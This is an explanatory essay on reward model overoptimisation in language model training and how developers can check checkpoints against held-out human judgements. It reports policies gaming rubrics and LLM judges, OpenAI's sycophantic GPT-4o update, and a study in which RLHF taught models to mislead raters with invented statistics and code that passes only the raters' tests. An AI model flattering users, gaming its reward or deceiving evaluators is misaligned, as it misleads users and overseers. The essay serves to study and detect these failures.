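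Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether removing the reward model also removes overoptimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained open research models called Pythia, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, and tried seven values of β for each. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

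Overoptimisation persisted. As the policies moved further from their starting point, their win rates rose and then fell. Policies with a loose limit on KL divergence often peaked after only a quarter of the data. The smallest model declined almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. Penalising length did not eliminate the problem. The curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, although a quadratic in the same distance fitted about equally well.

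A developer also could not have found the best policy by checking how accurately its implied rewards ranked preference pairs. For DPO and SLiC, this accuracy had little or no correlation with win rate. IPO showed a weak correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures.

Rafailov and colleagues blame the loss for leaving too much undetermined, because it compares only the chosen and rejected replies, not anything else the policy might write. Suppose a policy starts by writing the chosen reply 40% of the time, the rejected reply 40%, and a third, unjudged reply 20%. Training could cut the chosen reply to 4% and the rejected one to 0.4%. With β = 1, the loss would fall from 0.69 to 0.10, yet the policy would now write the unjudged reply 95.6% of the time.

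In a toy experiment with one preference pair, the researchers saw this kind of shift under all three methods. But on the Reddit summaries, the chosen replies became less likely even while the policy was improving, so a developer can't treat that drop alone as a warning. The experiments used small models, a narrow task and an LLM judge, but the researchers report similar trends for a Gemma model and for Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

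Later theory gives no reason to think DPO is safer than using a separate reward model. According to *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025), DPO finds the reward function closest to the true one among those the policy can express, and which one is closest depends on how often each pair of replies appears in the data. The resulting policy can reverse a preference or earn a lower average reward than the policy training started from. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) finds that RLHF suffers when the reward model is the weak part, and DPO when the policy is. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* concludes that the rewards implied by a language model often generalise worse than those from a separate reward model.

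### Reward models that give reasons

A generative reward model is a language model that writes a comparison of two replies and then picks the better one. It is still an intermediary between people's preferences and the policy, so all three links remain. Its advantage is that a developer can read its reasons and reject bad ones.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) gives an example of a reward model reaching the right verdict for the wrong reason. A user writes that they froze during a presentation. One reply sympathises and lists ways to recover, and the other explains the role of the amygdala and recommends more practice. The reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but it does so because that reply has bullet points. A policy trained on such verdicts may learn to add bullet points rather than sympathy.

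Lai and colleagues compared two generative reward models with almost equal accuracy on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences. Qwen3-14B scored 74.1% and RRM-32B scored 74.7%. When they used each to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B, with PPO, the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on other tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

The two reward models differed in their reasons. On HelpSteer3, 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts had unsound reasons, compared with 59.0% for RRM-32B. Lai and colleagues therefore defined a stricter score, which counts a verdict only if its reasons are also sound:

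strict score = accuracy × (1 − share of correct verdicts with unsound reasons)

This gives 44.5% for Qwen3-14B and 30.6% for RRM-32B. Across seven reward models, the trained policies' average results correlated much more closely with the strict score than with accuracy. The last two columns show the correlations recalculated from the paper's published scores, excluding RRM-32B.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, all seven | Strict score, all seven | Accuracy, six | Strict score, six |
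|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.366 | 0.947 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.382 | 0.924 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE arena votes | 0.220 | 0.963 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

Most of the strict score's advantage over accuracy comes from one reward model, RRM-32B, though the strict score still does better without it. With only seven reward models, the approximate 95% interval is 0.68 to 0.99 for the strict score's correlation of 0.947 and −0.53 to 0.88 for accuracy's correlation of 0.366.

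The judgements of soundness are also somewhat suspect. Google's Gemini 3 Pro first wrote a reference explanation for each pair. For HelpSteer3, it combined the comments of human annotators. The other two benchmarks record only which reply won, so Gemini wrote a justification for that result, even where a PPE label was one arena user's vote. Gemini then picked out the decisive points in the reference explanation and checked whether the reward model's reasons included them. Vague reasons failed, and a good reason could also fail if the reference didn't mention it.

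Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rate of unsound reasons as the reward model, from 1.6% to 5.6%, which is unsurprising when it also wrote and marked the reference answers. People checked its marking on 53 HelpSteer3 cases, all with reasons written by Qwen3-14B. Measured against their judgments, Gemini's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.90. That check supports its reading of one model's reasons on one dataset, but doesn't test the explanations it invented for the other two. Even sound reasons may not be what led the reward model to its verdict.

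R-Align also turns the idea into a training method that rewards a generative reward model only when its verdict is right and another model, GPT-OSS-120B, judges its reasons sound. Training Qwen3-14B on verdicts alone raised its accuracy on HelpSteer3 to 75.5%, but also raised its share of unsound reasons from 40.0% to 46.9%. With R-Align, accuracy reached 76.3% and the share of unsound reasons fell to 29.2%.

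A policy trained with the R-Align reward model averaged 61.7 across eight tests, compared with 59.4 for the verdict-only version and 53.9 before training. All of the gain from training came from three tests of general chat. On the other five, which covered maths, science, programming and following precise instructions, its scores fell by 0.4 to 1.4 points.

### Grading against a rubric

A rubric tells the judge what to look for. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write between 7 and 20 criteria for each prompt and label each one's importance. An LLM judge decides which criteria a reply meets, and one version of the reward is

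reward = weight of the criteria met / weight of all the criteria

with weights of 1.0 for "essential", 0.7 for "important", 0.3 for "optional" and 0.9 for avoiding a "pitfall". Here is an invented rubric with those weights for the student who has a cold, an exam and five leftover antibiotic tablets:

| Criterion | Weight | 30-word reply | 900-word reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that antibiotics don't treat colds | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
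| Avoids recommending an antibiotic dose | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Advises rest and fluids | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests ways to relieve symptoms | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Acknowledges the exam | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | | **0.72** | **1.00** |

The short reply is the blunt one from the earlier example. Suppose the long reply mentions antibiotics only on its second page, and suggests taking full doses of paracetamol with a cold remedy that already contains paracetamol. That advice could cause an overdose, but the reply gets full marks because the rubric doesn't mention paracetamol. The developer could add a criterion for it, but would have to foresee every other dangerous suggestion too.

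Rubrics can bring the reward closer to what a developer wants, because the developer can read and edit the criteria. However, they narrow the gap between reward and evaluation only for the qualities the rubric covers. The policy is also still trained on the reward, so it can exploit the judge's mistakes or the rubric's omissions.

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In their best method, the judge saw a rubric and gave each reply one overall grade, without fixed weights. Compared with having the judge simply grade each reply from 1 to 10, this method produced relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics by physicians, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam. A generic rubric shared by all prompts did worse.

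Part of the benefit came from reference answers. In a smaller experiment on HealthBench, policies scored 23.9% with plain grading, 31.7% when the judge also had a reference answer, and 35.9% with a rubric based on such answers. Rubrics written without reference answers gave 32.0%. GPT-4o-mini also graded the final HealthBench replies, so a policy that had learned to score well with it in training could have kept that advantage in the test. The exam result, which doesn't have this weakness, shows a smaller gain.

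In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much a policy exploits its judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B judging which rubric criteria its responses met. Every 25 steps, three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the criteria that the judge had newly credited the policy with meeting.

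With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of new credit that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science prompts. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. They gave credit for a two-part criterion when the reply met only one part, read claims into the reply that weren't there, or accepted something that was only on the same topic. On HealthBench, the medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

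Using a better judge in training didn't fix the rubric's omissions. When the three strong models had the rubric, they preferred the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the untrained policy on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric they preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for concision.

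Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a reason. In the rubrics they examined, 90.2% of the weight rewarded a reply for including something, and only 8.6% went to checking its truth or penalising unwanted content. As training continued, replies became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

Mahmoud and colleagues used one training run per setting, and their evidence about rubric weights is correlational. They checked the three strong models against medical and science experts on individual criteria, and found agreement in the range that other studies report between human graders. But only models judged whether the trained policy's replies were better overall. LLM judges usually favour longer replies, so that bias is unlikely to explain why they preferred the untrained policy. Asking them to grade concision separately may have pushed them towards shorter replies.

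*Rubric Dropout* offers a partial remedy by randomly leaving out 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that the policy can't depend on any single one. Within a step, all replies to a prompt are scored on the same shortened rubric, which keeps their rewards comparable. On science questions, the 8-billion-parameter policy's gold score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. On medical questions, dropout raised the average gold score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1%, but dropping half the criteria made no difference for the smallest policy.

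Other researchers try to repair rubrics before training starts. *RubricArmor* (2026) simulates a policy that exploits a rubric, then revises the rubric to catch the faults this exposes. It argues that fixed rubrics lack this protection, while rubrics that change during training react only to behaviour the policy has already shown. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead plants known biases in the judge to study how policies learn to exploit them. It lists sycophancy, self-praise and wordiness among the common exploits.

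### When a program can check the answer

Gunjal and colleagues point out that a verifiable reward is a rubric with one criterion, such as whether the answer matches the key or the code passes its unit tests. The policy can't raise this reward with a confident tone or extra headings. When the user needs only the correct answer, a verifiable reward replaces the learned reward model and brings training close to the evaluation. The policy can still exploit gaps in the rules, for example by writing code that handles only the tested cases.

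A correctness check doesn't measure much of what matters in conversation. If a student asks why their solution to an equation is wrong, a reply that explains the mistake and one that gives only the correct value of x both get a reward of 1. If every sampled reply is correct, the reward variance is zero and the policy learns nothing about explaining. A policy that is always right could still be curt, ignore a worried user or refuse a harmless request.

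Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* that developers can rarely specify suitable rules in advance for writing and translation. Their reward model, POLAR, scores how closely a reply resembles a reference reply. It first learns to recognise whether two replies came from the same language model, and then learns from human rankings. They report that the 7-billion-parameter version reached 85.5% accuracy on creative writing preferences, compared with 57.9% for earlier reward models. They also report that training with POLAR raised Llama 3.1 8B's average on 20 benchmarks from 47.4% to 56.3%. Developers who use POLAR have to supply good references, and a good reply that takes a different approach could still score poorly.

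The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work that combined verifiable rewards for questions with fixed answers and rubric rewards for open-ended ones. The combination did better than either reward alone. The survey also describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in a maths solution even when the final answer is right. The R-Align experiment trained only on preference verdicts and had small losses in maths and programming, which is another reason to keep verifiable rewards. But adding them doesn't correct the reward used for open-ended prompts, which have no answer to check.

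### What developers report using

Published accounts describe developers combining verifiable rewards with other training signals rather than relying on verifiable rewards alone. DeepSeek R1 used both verifiable rewards and preference reward models in its last stage. Lai and colleagues, many of whom work at the Chinese AI developer StepFun, call RLHF "indispensable" for subjective tasks, citing the papers on DeepSeek R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. For rubric training, Mahmoud and colleagues say that weak judges remain a common choice, partly because of cost, although their own results show how much a weak judge can be exploited.

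In these accounts, training for open-ended chat still depends on a model's judgement of quality, though that judgement may be a written verdict or a set of decisions about criteria instead of a single number. The evidence comes mostly from developers of open models and from Scale AI, which employs most of the researchers behind the three main rubric experiments. It doesn't show which training signals OpenAI, Anthropic or Google now use for their chat models, or how much weight they give each one.

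## How to check a reward model against held-out human judgements

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company's two public explanations describe how a worse model got through its tests, some of which involved real users.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update changed how the model used feedback, memory and fresher data, among other things, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The memory feature made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI published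 no measurements, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem came from the new signal.

Offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared prompts before release, generally looked good. In A/B tests, where a small number of users get the new model, people seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. But the testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and the release process had no specific test for it. OpenAI weighed the good results against its testers' unease and released the model.

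The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to consider problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier the same week, OpenAI had blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily.

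A useful check needs human judgements that don't share the reward's mistakes. OpenAI's A/B tests did collect real human judgements, but their measures include thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and such clicks were now also part of the reward. If people click thumbs-up on flattery, flattery raises both the reward and the test's thumbs-up count, however many users take part.

### What to hold out

A policy can do well on requests like those it was trained on without doing well on others. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) split InstructGPT's prompts by customer, so that no customer's prompts were in both the training and test data. They also removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, and took at most 200 from each user. Splitting the prompts at random would have been weaker, because one customer's near-identical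 requests could have ended up in both sets.

A reward model learns the habits of the people who label its training data, so those people are likely to approve of what it rewards. Ouyang and colleagues hired a group of labellers who had produced no training data. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training labellers did.

In another test, they divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% for labellers in the training data and 69.6% for the group left out, a drop of about three points. The small drop is reassuring, but the held-out labellers came from the same vendors as the others, and none of them were the customers who had written the prompts.

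Raters' instructions also matter. During training, Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to put helpfulness first. For the final evaluation, they switched the priority to truthfulness and harmlessness, which were what they really cared about. This made the evaluation a better check on the reward model, which might have overrated false replies that sounded helpful.

Old preference pairs can't show how well a reward model judges replies from a policy that has moved away from them, even if the prompts and raters are new. The pairs contain replies from earlier models, so a frozen reward model's accuracy on them stays the same however much the policy changes.

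KL divergence indicates how far those old replies can be from the trained policy's. At 10 nats per reply, a typical reply from the trained policy is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely under that policy as under the starting one. A developer would need to draw roughly 22,000 replies per prompt from the starting policy to expect one like the trained policy's, and preference datasets usually contain only a handful per prompt.

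*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an early OpenAI experiment on summarising Reddit posts, compared human judgements with ROUGE, an automatic score that counts words and phrases shared with a reference summary. ROUGE agreed with labellers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from the initial models, but on only about 50%, no better than guessing, when the summaries came from a model trained on human feedback. The paper's reward models still agreed with labellers on 62% of comparisons between the newer summaries.

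Reward models are also less accurate on newer replies. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) found that one of Anthropic's reward models was 74% accurate on replies mostly from early models, 70% on replies picked by best-of-N, and 67% on replies from policies trained with RLHF. Part of the drop is probably because better replies are harder to tell apart, which would also affect human raters.

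Bai and colleagues also ran the check described earlier that uses a second reward model fitted to the other half of the preference data. They tried seven sizes of policy and seven sizes of test reward model, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The two scores eventually diverged in all cases, but they did so later with larger reward models.

This check needs no new votes, so a developer can run it at every step. But the held-out votes come from the same raters and cover the same kinds of reply, so the two reward models may share errors. The developer has good reason to worry if the second model's score stops rising, but even if it keeps rising, people may still disagree with both models.

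### Comparing checkpoints with the starting model

Asking people directly is slower but doesn't depend on a second reward model. Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against one reward model, varying the KL penalty so that some moved much further from the starting policy than others. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with those the Reddit users had written.

With light optimisation, people liked the summaries more than before. With stronger optimisation, their preference fell while the reward model predicted that it would keep rising, and eventually the reward model's scores ran opposite to people's choices. This is the same rise and fall that later simulations found with gold reward models, but here with human votes. (The reward model was an early version, and the policies came from separate training runs, so the result doesn't show how one run changes over time.)

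Bai and colleagues came closer to following a single run. They saved snapshots of the policy during training, including the initial one, and had crowdworkers chat with two snapshots at a time, choosing between their replies at every turn. These choices gave each snapshot a rating on the same scale as chess or arena ratings. The ratings rose a lot during training, but much less than the reward model's scores had predicted.

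Part of that gap came from a difference in the conversations being scored, not from overoptimisation. During training, the policy wrote only the last reply in a conversation that other models had started, whereas in the crowdworkers' conversations the tested models wrote every reply. When Bai and colleagues had the reward model score the conversations that the crowdworkers had judged, much of the gap disappeared. Such a comparison should therefore use reward scores for the same replies that people rate, not scores from the training log.

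Taken together, these experiments suggest the following procedure:

1. Before training, set aside prompts, recruit raters who will produce no training data, and decide how many comparisons each checkpoint will get.
2. Save checkpoints at rising KL divergence from the starting model. Bai and colleagues found that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of KL divergence, so checkpoints at 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 nats should be about evenly spaced in reward.
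3. At each checkpoint, generate a new reply to every held-out prompt, and pair it with a reply from the starting model. Hide the models' names, randomise which reply comes first, and mix the checkpoints together so that raters don't judge all the late ones when they are tired.
4. Have the reward model score the same pairs, and use the Bradley-Terry formula to turn each difference in score into a predicted chance of winning. The average of these is a predicted win rate, which can share a scale with the human one.
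5. Plot both win rates, and stop where the predicted one keeps rising and the human one doesn't.

Here are invented results with 800 comparisons at each checkpoint. For simplicity, the reward rises by the same amount on every prompt.

| KL divergence, nats | Gain in reward | Predicted win rate | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 57% | 56% |
| 4 | 0.6 | 65% | 62% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 71% | 64% |
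| 16 | 1.2 | 77% | 61% |
| 25 | 1.5 | 82% | 55% |

Each human win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points. At 9 nats, the prediction is already 7 points too high, far more than noise would explain. The checkpoint may still be a good one, since a reward model can overestimate a real improvement. The drop in human win rate from 64% to 55% by the last checkpoint is also clear, so the developer shouldn't use that last checkpoint.

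The choice between 4 and 9 nats is harder. The human win rates differ by 2 points, which is less than the standard error of 2.4 points, while the predicted win rate rises by 6 points. A cautious developer would take the checkpoint at 4 nats, where the predicted and human win rates still roughly agree. A developer who wanted to know which checkpoint is better would have raters compare the two directly, instead of inferring the result from separate comparisons with the starting model. Bai and colleagues note that such ratings may not be transitive, meaning that A's lead over C need not equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C.

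The starting model is a better opponent than a fixed set of human answers, because a win rate above 50% against it means that training helped. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues reported win rates against a 175-billion-parameter model that they had trained on written demonstrations. Reinforcement learning at that size started from this model.

### How many comparisons to collect

To detect a true win rate p at the usual 5% significance level, with an 80% chance of success, a developer needs about

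n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

comparisons. The 1.96 guards against mistaking noise for a difference, and the 0.84 gives the 80% chance of detecting a real one.

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 190 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 52% | 4,900 |

Halving the lead roughly quadruples the number of observations needed to detect it. A 90% chance of detecting it requires about a third more observations than an 80% chance. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of LLM judges in medicine, used the 90% standard and calculated that detecting a 65% win rate takes about 114 observations, close to the 113 from the same formula.

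These numbers count independent comparisons that produce a winner. If a quarter of votes are ties and the developer discards them, the developer needs 1,040 votes to end up with 780. Several votes on the same pair contain less information than the same number of votes on different pairs. With three raters per pair and votes that correlate at 0.27 (about the level of agreement in MultiPref), detecting a 55% win rate takes about 1,200 votes on 400 prompts, instead of 780 votes on 780 prompts. Using three raters per pair may still be worthwhile if good prompts are scarcer than raters.

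The choice of prompts changes the size of one model's lead over another. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) finds that open-ended prompts tend to shrink the lead, while prompts that bring out differences in quality widen it and so reduce the number of votes needed. Testing only on such prompts could save money, but the win rate would no longer describe ordinary use.

**The best checkpoint's score is too high.** Suppose a developer compares each of ten checkpoints with the starting model 200 times, and all ten are exactly as good as that model. Each measured win rate has a standard error of 3.5 points. The highest of ten independent random errors is on average about 1.5 standard errors above zero, so the best checkpoint's measured win rate will average about 55.4%, although its true win rate is 50%. There is about a 22% chance that at least one checkpoint looks significantly better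 than the starting model.

The same effect, usually called the winner's curse, can inflate the score of the best of several private variants on Arena. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) studies it on public leaderboards, such as the one for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, where the top score was beaten 13 times in 2025. Scores near the top of a leaderboard tend to be too high, and those near the bottom too low. The paper recommends publishing how often each model would hold each rank if the random variation in scores had been different, and a developer could do the same for checkpoints.

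The simplest remedy is to choose a checkpoint with one batch of votes and estimate its win rate with another. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) tested this on loops that repeatedly rewrite an instruction and keep the version with the best score. After 19 rounds with the smallest selection set, the measured improvement was 10.8 points too high on average. Checking the final instruction on 64 fresh items removed the bias. Selecting with only 16 items and then checking on 64 fresh ones gave a smaller typical error than using the same 64 items for both steps.

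If noise led the developer to choose the wrong checkpoint, fresh ratings will give an unbiased estimate of that checkpoint's quality, but they won't correct the choice. The ratings also stop being fresh once the developer uses them to choose again, for instance by going back to the second-best checkpoint after a disappointing result.

### Combining a small human sample with many cheap scores

An LLM judge can compare 10,000 pairs of replies for less than it costs to have people compare a few hundred, but its win rate may be wrong by an unknown amount. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, uses the human sample to correct the judge. It estimates the human win rate as

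λ × (judge's win rate on the pairs without human votes) + (human win rate − λ × judge's win rate, both on the pairs with human votes)

where λ sets how much to rely on the judge. As long as people vote on a random sample of the same pairs, the judge's bias appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and cancels out on average. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, prove that this holds for any fixed λ, however biased the judge is.

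Suppose the judge prefers the trained model on 60% of 10,000 pairs. People vote on 500 more, chosen at random, and prefer the trained model on 55% of them, while the judge prefers it on 63%. The judge's higher figure on the 500 suggests that the sample happened to include prompts that suit the trained model, so the human figure is probably a little high too. If the judge and the voters agree on 68% of pairs, the possible estimates are:

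| Method | Estimated human win rate | Standard error, points |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 60.0% | 0.5, ignoring bias |
| People alone | 55.0% | 2.2 |
| Combined, λ = 1 | 52.0% | 2.6 |
| Combined, λ = 0.34 | 54.0% | 2.1 |

With λ = 1, the method takes the judge's 60% and subtracts the full 8 points by which the judge exceeded the voters. This is unbiased but less precise than using the human votes alone, because the judge disagrees with people so often that the correction is noisy. The best value of λ is 0.34, which moves the human estimate about a third of the way towards the λ = 1 estimate and gives a slightly smaller error than the human votes alone.

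The 68% is realistic. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 as a judge agreed with human voters on 68.34% of about 55,000 comparisons. The paper therefore trains a classifier to predict where the judge and people will agree, and uses the judge's labels selectively.

When the pairs without human votes greatly outnumber those with them, the fraction of human labels saved is about the square of the correlation between the judge and people. In the example, the correlation of 0.35 saves about 12%, so 500 votes give about as precise an estimate as 565 would without the judge. To save half the votes, the judge would need a correlation of 0.71, which for roughly even votes means agreeing with people about 85% of the time. Prediction-powered inference with current judges therefore saves only a modest share of votes about chat, though it may save much more on tasks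 where judges and people agree more often.

A high correlation between a judge's scores and a person's can overstate how well the judge compares models. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) points out that when two models answer the same prompts, the correlation that matters is between the judge's and the person's differences in score. Both might give low marks to replies on hard prompts and high marks to replies on easy ones, so their scores would correlate well even if they didn't agree at all on which model wrote the better reply.

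Gao, Sicilia and Shi tested the method on six sets of machine translation data. They note that even a score that falls as human judgements rise can reduce the number of votes needed, because a consistent mistake is easy to correct. A developer could therefore use the reward as the automatic score, even after overoptimisation has begun. But the developer has to estimate the correction from votes on the current checkpoint's replies, since the reward model's bias may be larger than it was at the previous checkpoint.

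The usual formulas also assume that the developer doesn't choose what to label next based on earlier votes. Developers may want to send more votes to the checkpoints that look closest, but this would break that assumption. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) develops a version that stays valid when the choice of model pairs depends on earlier results.

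### When training makes the raters worse

These checks treat human votes as the standard. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests whether RLHF can make those votes less reliable by teaching a policy to produce wrong answers that people accept.

The study used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The raters, 35 people with experience of reading and question-answering, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide whether the choice was correct. In the second, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run the program and write their own tests. For each task, the policy answered 250 questions before and after PPO, and the raters judged the replies without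 knowing which version had written them.

For the questions, the researchers trained one policy on a reward model fitted to human judgements of similar arguments and another on a reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, but approval did:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, points | Raters' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong answers approved, before and after |
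|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, arena reward | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

After the model was trained on the task-specific reward, the raters did worse than chance. The reward came from people who had judged arguments without a time limit, so careful judgements in the training data didn't prevent the problem.

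The trained policies defended wrong answers with invented statistics, selective quotations and more consistent reasoning. Before training, a policy might argue for answer A and end up defending B, which exposed the error. After training, wrong programs were harder to read and more often passed the few tests raters wrote. In one example, the trained policy's program passed every test the rater tried but only 26.8% of the full set, while the original policy's program passed 58.3% of the full set.

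Raters spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs than on the original's, an average of 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't simply making less effort. Policies trained on actual correctness became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. The faulty reward is therefore a more likely cause than reinforcement learning in general.

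The programming result is the least surprising of the three. The reward depended on whether a program passed the two simplest tests, so training was bound to favour programs that pass simple tests. The researchers chose two because raters in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests each. The arena result is more worrying, because developers commonly use such votes. Still, the policies had only about 7 billion parameters, the raters judged only whether an answer was right, and three minutes is very little time for a passage of about 5,000 tokens.

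With this failure, the reward and the human win rate would rise together in a checkpoint plot, so the developer would see no reason to stop training. To detect it, the developer should mix in some prompts with known answers and track how often raters approve of wrong replies at each checkpoint. Detecting an increase as large as the one with the task-specific reward would take only about 65 wrong replies from each checkpoint, at 80% power. If raters approve of wrong replies more often as training goes on, a higher win rate on the other prompts is weak evidence of quality.

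One alternative is to use experts and give them more time. The answer key for the passage questions came from three to five people working without a time limit, and some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that something was off about GPT-4o when the A/B tests looked fine. But experts can also be wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check their own model can be misled in the same way as paid raters.

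Researchers have also used other models to help raters by breaking a task into parts, writing test cases, criticising a reply or debating its merits. Generated tests might have helped with the programs, since they could include the large or unusual inputs that raters didn't try. According to Wen, Zhong and colleagues, evaluations of most such methods had not yet included subtle, misleading errors. A helper trained on similar preferences might also miss the same errors as the rater.

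For some questions, the best judgement comes later. The student with leftover antibiotics may love a reassuring reply at first but think less of it once a pharmacist explains the mistake. OpenAI's plan to weigh long-term satisfaction follows this logic, although its explanations don't describe how it would measure this. Delayed ratings also have problems, because many users won't answer, those who do may differ from the rest, and some will never find out that the advice was wrong.

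### What the check costs

Wen, Zhong and colleagues paid raters up to $3 for a three-minute judgement about a passage and up to $9 for a ten-minute judgement about a program. At those rates, collecting 800 judgements for each of five checkpoints would cost at most $12,000 and take 200 hours for passages, or at most $36,000 and about 670 hours for programs. Twenty raters working five hours a day would need two days for the passages and about a week for the programs. Comparing two replies would take longer than judging one, and recruiting and training raters would cost extra.

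Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days to train their 6.7-billion-parameter policy with reinforcement learning, and collecting its preference data took thousands of hours of labelling. After that much work, a few hundred more hours to find out whether the result is better seems reasonable, but less so for each of the dozens of small experiments that lead up to a release. In those experiments, a held-out reward model and an LLM judge can rule out the worst candidates first.

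The human check is most useful on the final, combined model and whenever developers change the reward. OpenAI had tested the GPT-4o changes separately, and each had looked like an improvement. Delaying the release two days for this check would have taken about as long as the company then spent watching the released model before it acted, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. But another 4,000 quick preference votes might only have repeated the A/B result, because users already liked the model. Raters would have needed instructions to look for unjustified agreement, or enough expertise and time to notice it on their own.

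A win rate can also hide a rare but serious fault. If a new model is slightly better in 99% of conversations and dangerously agreeable in the other 1%, it will win most comparisons, however many votes the developer collects. Someone who reads 300 randomly chosen conversations has a 95% chance of finding at least one of the bad ones, provided they can recognise the fault when they see it.
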